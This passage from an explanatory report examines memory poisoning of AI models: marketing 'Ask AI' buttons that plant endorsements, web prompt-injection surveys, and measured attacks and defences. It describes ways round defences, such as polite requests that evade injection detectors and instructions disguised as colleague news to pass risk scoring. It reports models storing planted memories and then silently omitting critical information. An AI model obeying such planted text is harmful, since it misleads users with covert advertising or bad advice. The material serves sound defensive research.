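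He also shows that people have ordinary uses for the buttons. On one well-known food blog, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe and 745 times for a summary. These figures don't show how many of the prompts also included an instruction to save a memory, but they make it hard to treat every AI button as an attack.

Markee's example of good practice is less convincing. A button on a recipe for air-fried cod provides a prompt asking the assistant to summarise the page and to associate the site with expertise in cod recipes and quick seafood dinners for future reference. Markee calls this transparent because the user can read the prompt before sending it, but Microsoft would classify almost identical wording as poisoning.

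The marketers' case is much stronger if the user can read the prompt before pressing send than if the chat starts at once. Microsoft says the prompts run automatically after the click, and Reflectiz, in *How "Ask AI" Buttons Silently Alter LLM Memory*, says they run without confirmation in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Markee says users can edit the prompt first. OpenAI told Tenable in 2025 that it had added protections against prompts that submit themselves, so the behaviour may differ between products and versions.

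The bookmark comparison is also limited because a bookmark does nothing until the user opens it, while a stored endorsement can influence an answer months later, and nothing labels that answer as an advertisement. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements without meaningful consent. That comparison seems closer for buttons that mention only a summary.

The same link can be honest or deceptive depending on its label. A button that says "Save this site to my assistant's memory", and does only that, is neither deceptive nor an attack. A button that says "Summarise" and also stores an endorsement is deceptive marketing. It is also a security attack, because the company changes data in someone else's account without permission. The company's good reputation and modest aims make the attack less severe, but the change is still unauthorised. Anyone who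 reports such a link to a reward programme would still have to meet that programme's conditions.

Planted recommendations hurt honest businesses as well as users. Search Engine Journal points out that businesses that work honestly to appear in AI answers now compete with others that may be planting their recommendations.

### Later sightings

Reflectiz, a company that sells website monitoring, found more of these buttons on live websites in the summer of 2026. One was on the blog of a company that sells software for managing users' consent. The blog offered summaries through ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Grok, but the prompt also contained an instruction for the assistant to mark the site as a source of expertise.

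The other belonged to a web security company. On pages comparing itself with competitors, the company invited readers to ask an AI for a second opinion, but the prompt behind the Grok button instructed the assistant to rely only on the company's own article and to save its domain as a trusted source. This is harder to defend than the cod recipe, because the reader clicked to get an independent view and the prompt ruled one out.

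Reflectiz repeats Microsoft's count and adds no total of its own. It quotes the prompts but doesn't show that an assistant stored them, and it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its findings are still useful because anyone could have checked the buttons by inspecting the pages. They also suggest that the practice continued after Microsoft publicized it.

Larger surveys have looked for a different kind of injection, with the instructions in the page itself. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two other sources, and confirmed about 15,300 injections. Of these, 1,521 on 139 hosts were attempts to manipulate a reputation, for example by promoting a product or demanding a positive review.

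Even these totals can exaggerate how widespread a practice is, because one website owner can account for many injections. Of the 542 injections that told models to cite a particular source, 541 used one template on a single host.

When the researchers tested such instructions on 13 models, the success rate was at most 8%, reached on smaller models reading plain text. When the software kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A marketer who knew these results would have good reason to prefer a link, which presents the request as the user's own.

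The survey probably missed most links of this kind because Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a polite request to remember a website doesn't need such a phrase. Most of the page injections are also attempts to change the current answer, so they are better evidence of the motive than of persistence.

Google found the same motive in its own scan in April 2026. Some sites had injected text to make assistants promote their businesses over others, and an automated marketing tool seemed to have written at least one of the prompts. According to SecurityWeek, Google also searched for known injection patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. This method would also tend to miss polite requests.

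### Why few reports don't mean few victims

Neither Microsoft nor Reflectiz identifies a user whose assistant recommended a company because of a planted memory. Most confirmed cases of an assistant storing a planted memory still come from researchers testing their own accounts.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that most demonstrations of memory poisoning come from researchers and that attackers do not yet use it widely. This is one expert's judgement, unsupported by a count. It is compatible with Microsoft's findings, since the 31 companies were not attackers in the usual sense and Microsoft did not show that their prompts had worked.

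The shortage of victims is only limited reassurance, because victims can't easily recognise what has happened. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested assistants on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. In every trial, two of the five models saved a false user preference for short answers without warnings after summarising a web page with one planted line. Later, 93% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and 84% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's left out something critical, almost always without mentioning the omission. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so even a user who checks the facts may find nothing wrong. A recommendation for a real company with a decent product would be just as hard to question.

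Users who do notice a manipulated answer may think the model made it up. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), which studies hostile apps inside ChatGPT, argues that people tend to make this mistake and that it discourages security reports. The paper doesn't measure this, but it fits how people usually talk about strange AI answers.

A rough calculation with assumed values shows how much this matters. Suppose 1,000 people have a planted recommendation in memory. If 2% of them notice something odd, 10% of those trace it to memory and 5% of those report it publicly, the expected number of reports is

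1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1

The chance of no report would then be about 90%. If the planted memory instead made the assistant refuse every request, so that all 1,000 people noticed, and the other values stayed the same, the expected number of reports would be 5 and the chance of no report would fall below 1%. A lack of reports is therefore much better evidence against widespread denial of service than against widespread manipulation.

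Organisations also have trouble finding the cause. Kasabji notes that a poisoned memory may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to detect. Rob O'Connor, a security chief at the technology company Insight, told IT Pro that the effects may not become visible for weeks or months. Microsoft's queries can search at most 30 days of raw data, so they would miss a link that someone clicked six weeks before the first strange recommendation. A log of changes to the assistant's memory could fill the gap, but few organisations keep one.

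The companies that run the assistants hold the stored memories, so they could come much closer to counting the people affected than another survey of web pages would. They could search for entries that call a business a trusted source and check how many began with a pre-filled link. They would need to check how each entry arose, because some users will have asked for one on purpose.

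## Tests of defences and ways to recover

An assistant that never saved anything new would be almost immune to planted memories. In *MemPoison*'s control test, where the software rejected every update, the assistant gave the attacker's answer in only 3.7% of tests. But it also correctly answered only 2.2% of the questions that depended on a legitimate update. A low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence is useful unless the study also measures how much the defence impairs ordinary use.

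Defences can act before the product writes a memory, while the memory is in storage, when the product recalls it, or just before the assistant acts on it.

### Before the write

A common first check is a classifier, which reads a candidate memory and flags text that looks like an attack. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested the classifier in Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis checks the format of each entry, searches for passwords and other secrets, and looks for phrases typical of injected commands. It can also use a language model to judge untrusted text. Its best configuration caught 83% of the indirect injections in a standard collection.

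Karunanidhi then added 360 plain false statements to the memory, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists. A model had written them in one pass, with no tuning. The classifier blocked none of them. They made up about 1.2% of the memory, yet the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

Karunanidhi argues that a better classifier would not have helped, because nothing in the text shows that the number is wrong, and a program that already had the right number would not need the memory. This is convincing for a check that reads only the new entry, but a check that can also compare the entry with what the user said earlier has more information.

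The GhostWriter attack uses polite requests to expose a similar weakness. Torres, Shrestha and Misra introduced it in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) and tested it on five memory systems and four models. They sent agents emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios. One email presented an outsider as a new colleague who should receive copies of contracts.

The write rate of about 98% and activation rate of about 60% given earlier are averages from these tests. Torres and colleagues describe activation as measured after retrieval, and retrieval averaged 94% on two of the models. Multiplying the three rates suggests that the whole attack succeeds about 55% of the time.

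One prompt-injection detector caught none of these messages. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to look for injections caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that made the same request politely.

Classifiers also reject harmless text. Karunanidhi tested several on ordinary sentences containing words common in attacks. Two widely used detectors flagged 42.8% of the sentences, while Aegis flagged 3.5% with its language model switched on. Someone who works in computer security could lose many legitimate memories to those two detectors.

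A check against the user's intent tests whether saving a memory fits what the user requested. If the user asked only for a summary, a call to the memory tool looks out of place, even if the entry seems innocent. This check works well against the document attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, but less well when the assistant has a standing rule to save anything useful, because almost any write then fits the rule.

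The product can also ask the user to confirm each write, but SafeBreach got past this on Gemini, and the contracts email would give a user little reason to refuse. None of the experiments in this section tested confirmation with real people.

A firmer option is to have ordinary software outside the model block the memory tool whenever the conversation contains a stranger's text. An attacker can't get around this rule by rewording the text, but the rule has to cover every route an attack could take, and ChatGPT's version did not when Radware tested it. The rule also prevents the user from saving anything useful from a document.

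### Scoring a memory's risk

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues built against GhostWriter, gives candidate memories scores for risk. Its middle setting shows how this works. A language model rates the entry's type, t, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction. It also rates the origin, o, from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The risk is

V = t × (1 − o)

and the software rejects the entry if V is 0.6 or more. A separate score for usefulness must also be high enough.

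An instruction in an untrusted email (o = 0.2) has a risk of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the software rejects it. A new work procedure from the same email has t = 0.7 and a risk of 0.56, so it passes. Contact details have t = 0.1 and a risk of 0.08, and a plain fact has a risk of 0, whoever wrote it. An attacker can therefore stay under the limit by presenting an instruction as news about a colleague. This probably helps explain why the setting still let through 70–84% of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

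The strictest setting uses a seven-item checklist, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model. This cut the write rate to an average of 15% on three of the models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, applied the checklist badly and had a write rate of 77%.

Torres and colleagues then added a screen that reviewed memories again at recall. With both parts running, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models, and about 20% on Llama. On the memory system they report in most detail, scores for how closely answers matched the reference fell slightly, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another system, ExpeL, lost more as the settings became stricter.

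That is a large improvement, though 12% is still high if the attacker can send more emails. The attackers in the study also did not know about the defence. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and an attacker who knew the weights could tailor messages to them.

### Attacks that look harmless when they arrive

Checks before the write have a further limit, because some entries become harmful only later. *MemPoison* compares three kinds of attack in 1,227 cases on ten models:

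- A single entry is harmful by itself, such as a false address for a company's server.
- Several entries each look plausible, but together they lead the assistant to the false address.
- One entry does nothing until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

The table gives the percentage of tests in which the assistant produced the attacker's answer. The last column gives accuracy without an attack.

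| Defence | All attacks | Single entry | Several entries | Waits for a trigger | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Comparison with trusted memories before the write | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Language model as judge before the write | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Prompt Guard, an injection classifier, before the write | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
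| Filter for unusual entries before the write | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources at recall | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Comparison, unusual-entry filter and source ranking together | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

Comparing new entries with trusted memories stopped about nine in ten of the successful single-entry attacks, which supports the idea that context helps a filter catch false statements. It stopped fewer than two-thirds of the successful attacks that were split across several entries. A filter that reads one fragment at a time has no basis for rejecting it, and a filter that runs when an entry is saved can't check it against the questions the user will ask later.

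Ranking by source did almost nothing against attacks that used a single entry, but it was the best individual defence against attacks spread over several. A spread attack needs all its entries to be retrieved together, so pushing one of them out of the results can be enough to stop it. The combination of defences worked best because its parts fail in different cases.

The accuracy column understates how much the defences interfere with normal use. In the runs without an attack, the assistant received only background records, which the comparison check and the unusual-entry filter were set to admit automatically. The combination's 93.8% accuracy therefore doesn't show how many real updates it would reject. Where a defence had an adjustable threshold, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of harmless memories, accepting the loss of about one in seven.

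Dash and colleagues likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly.

### While the memory is in storage

A product can store a trust score with each memory entry and lower it over time. Sunil and colleagues proposed this for a medical records agent, hoping that old poisoned entries would gradually lose influence. They found the trust threshold hard to set, because the agent rejected every entry when it was too strict and let subtle attacks through when it was too loose. Lowering scores with age also affects genuine memories, such as a drug allergy that the patient mentioned two years ago and still has.

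Trust scores based on a memory entry's text are easy to manipulate. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a false statement written in a confident tone can receive a high score. The paper proposes setting an entry's trust to the lower of its source score and its content score. For example, an entry with a source score of 0.2 and a content score of 0.9 would get 0.2.

Defences that judge a memory entry by its origin need an accurate record of that origin, and the assistant can corrupt the record. Suppose an agent reads a stranger's web page and writes a note about it. If the software treats the note as the agent's own work, the stranger's claim now appears to come from a trusted source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and proposes permanently recording the origin when the product first writes the information,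 then keeping that record attached through every later summary.

Origin records also help after an attack, since they let someone find every entry that came from a particular email. They do not show whether an entry is true, since a stranger's web page may give the correct train time and the user may misremember it.

### At recall

Karunanidhi's experiments show how hard it is to turn a source label into a good ranking. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum:

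score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust + smaller terms

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If the smaller terms are equal, an untrusted memory comes out ahead when its lead in similarity is greater than

0.7 × w_t / w_s

With the product's default weights, w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, the required lead was 0.175. The false statements copied the wording of the likely questions, which gave them a lead of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.544, and tested different mixtures of trusted and untrusted material:

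| Contents of the memory | Correct answers without source ranking | With default weights | With raised weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements untrusted, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False statements plus much harmless untrusted text | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the correct answers came from untrusted sources | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% makes the defence look better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer to the questions, so removing it also removed distractions. In the last row, the raised weight removed all the untrusted material, including the answers, because in a memory with hundreds of entries about one person, some trusted entry is nearly always similar enough to push out an untrusted one.

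Karunanidhi recognises this as a possible denial of service. Anyone who could get a genuine source marked as untrusted could prevent the assistant from recalling its contents, much as the attack by Noor and Jiang caused a defence to reject legitimate invitations. The assistant usually admitted that it did not know, which is better than a confident false answer but of little use to someone who needs the information.

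The proposed alternative is a quota that limits untrusted memories to a set number of places in the results, so that neither trusted nor untrusted material could completely crowd out the other. Karunanidhi has not built it, and a planted memory could still take one of the reserved places.

Another approach is to have a model review each memory before the assistant uses it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested this on five long conversations with no attacks in them. The reviewing model read each recalled memory alone, without the question or the original conversation. It discarded only 2.2% of the memories, but because the assistant recalled ten at a time, it discarded at least one for 14.9% of questions.

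An annotator checked 50 of the discarded memories, with Bhowmik deciding four uncertain cases, and found good grounds for discarding only two. Of the rest, 26 were relevant to the question, but the assistant went from a right answer to a wrong one in only three cases. Overall accuracy did not measurably change, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. It also provides no evidence about how many attacks the review would stop.

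A separate check before the write blocked 0.4% of harmless conversation turns. Together, the two model-based checks increased the agent's token use by only 4.5%, which is a poor reason to leave them out. A badly calibrated filter is the larger risk. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, an earlier test of prompt-injection defences, in which false alarms from one detector cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

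The first version of Bhowmik's study reported that the review lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but about two-thirds of that drop came from running the defended agent on a different model. Comparisons between defences in separate papers can mislead in the same way, because the papers often use different models and memory systems.

### Before the assistant acts

Even if a planted entry gets through every earlier check, the software can limit which actions it can influence. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps each memory's origin in the platform's own records, where text in the memory cannot alter it. Before the agent acts, the software compares that origin with the risk of the action. A note from a stranger's email might then help the assistant suggest a restaurant, but could not determine who receives a payment.

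The limit has to cover every tool that could carry out the action, which Antigravity's confirmations did not.

Such limits can also be too strict. Louck objects that MemLineage, an earlier design that tracks where information comes from, never lets information from untrusted sources support an action, even when it is legitimate. For example, if a supplier sends a genuine change of address, the user would want the assistant to use it, perhaps after checking with a second source.

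Limits on actions are most valuable against data theft, unauthorised payments and changes to files, where the attacker needs the assistant to use a tool. They do not prevent bad advice. For example, a planted preference for one cloud provider can work through the assistant's answer alone, with the user making the purchase.

### Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot

In June 2026 Microsoft described how it protects memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. The description is not an independent test, and it gives no rates for attacks or false alarms.

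According to Microsoft, classifiers inspect content for injected prompts and remove them before Copilot saves anything. A second safeguard, called Task Adherence, checks whether the tool Copilot is about to use matches what the user wanted. Microsoft says it designed this check to run on every explicit memory write, but does not say whether the check also covers memories that Copilot forms without a request.

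Copilot also records each memory update in the organisation's audit logs. Security staff can search these events and set up alerts, and they can use eDiscovery, the organisation's existing legal search tool, to find and remove AI-related data. This logging is available now, and Microsoft's further goal is to trace a memory from the document Copilot read to the later answers it influenced.

Microsoft also sets out five design principles:

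- Establish the user's intent and the information's origin before saving it.
- Enforce access and separation in ordinary software, since instructions to the model are not a reliable boundary.
- Treat each recall as a new decision about risk, because a memory may have become outdated or someone may have tampered with it.
- Give security teams a full record of what changed, when, why and from where.
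- Let users review, edit and delete what the assistant remembers.

The principles address most of the failures in the experiments. The second principle would have helped against several attacks that persuaded a model to ignore its own restrictions. But a sound principle can be poorly implemented, as Karunanidhi found with source ranking. Outsiders would need to attack Copilot under realistic conditions to learn how well these safeguards work.

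### Finding the entry

Deleting a planted memory usually works if someone knows which one to delete. *MemPoison* reports that removing the planted entries from the results corrected the wrong answer in 95.7% of single-entry cases, 92.2% of those with a trigger and 88.9% of those spread over several entries. The researchers had planted the entries themselves, so they knew which ones to remove.

A user whose assistant refuses every request at least knows that something is wrong, and an entry telling the assistant to answer every question with an apology is easy to spot in the list of memories. Deleting the entry immediately confirms that it was the cause, because the assistant starts working again.

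Users have none of these advantages against hidden manipulation. The "Memory updated" notice appears when they have least reason to worry, and nothing later prompts them to check the list of saved memories. A user who does check may find a sensible-looking note about a colleague or a supplier. If the attack consists of three harmless-looking notes, deleting one may or may not stop it. Because the assistant's answers looked normal during the attack, normal answers after the deletion don't prove that the repair worked.

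A notice about a saved memory would help more if it showed the memory's source as well as its content. A label such as "Saved from an email by an unknown sender" would give the user a reason to question the memory. A similar label beside an answer that relies on the memory would help when the user is about to act on that answer.

### Recovery for a user

The demonstrations suggest the following order:

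1. Open the list of memories in the product's settings. Asking the assistant what it remembers is less reliable, because the planted entry may affect its reply.
2. Copy the suspicious entry and its date, if the product shows one. The wording may help to identify the document or link it came from.
3. Delete the entry and any copies of it, which the agents in *MemoryDojo* sometimes made.
4. Delete the chat in which it appeared if the assistant can search old chats, and remove the hostile email, file or invitation. Otherwise the assistant may read the same text again.
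5. Check custom instructions, scheduled tasks, connected accounts, any search history the assistant uses and, for a coding assistant, its rule files and list of tools.
6. Ask an affected question in a new chat, then in a temporary chat that doesn't use memory. A clear difference suggests that something in memory still matters, though ordinary variation between answers can also cause one.
7. Review what happened while the entry was active, such as messages sent, purchases made, code accepted and advice followed.

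Turning memory off is a sensible stopgap, but it doesn't change settings or connected accounts. If the attack ran a program on the user's computer, the computer needs cleaning too.

### Recovery for an organisation

An organisation should first suspend the affected assistant's ability to send messages, make payments or change files, while keeping a copy of its memory as evidence. Staff can then search the audit logs for the update that created the malicious memory entry. They can also look for the same source in other accounts, because an attacker who emailed one employee may have emailed hundreds, and most may not have noticed.

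The organisation needs to remove the source and the stored copies together, as TomWikiAssist's operator found. If nobody can identify all the copies, the organisation can restore an older version of the memory. Torres and colleagues reset their agents this way between tests. In a real office, a reset would also erase every legitimate memory saved since the older version, and it would achieve nothing if that version already contained a dormant entry.

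Karunanidhi could undo the attack more precisely, because the experiment had recorded an identifier for each planted memory. Organisations rarely know in advance which entries are hostile, but a record of every entry's source would let them remove everything from one sender and keep the rest.

The review of past actions has to start from the date the false entry was stored. Suppose an assistant stored a false supplier address on 1 March, someone noticed an odd payment on 20 April, and staff deleted the entry two days later. Every payment to that supplier since 1 March needs checking. If the organisation keeps logs for only 30 days, it will have no record of the first three weeks.
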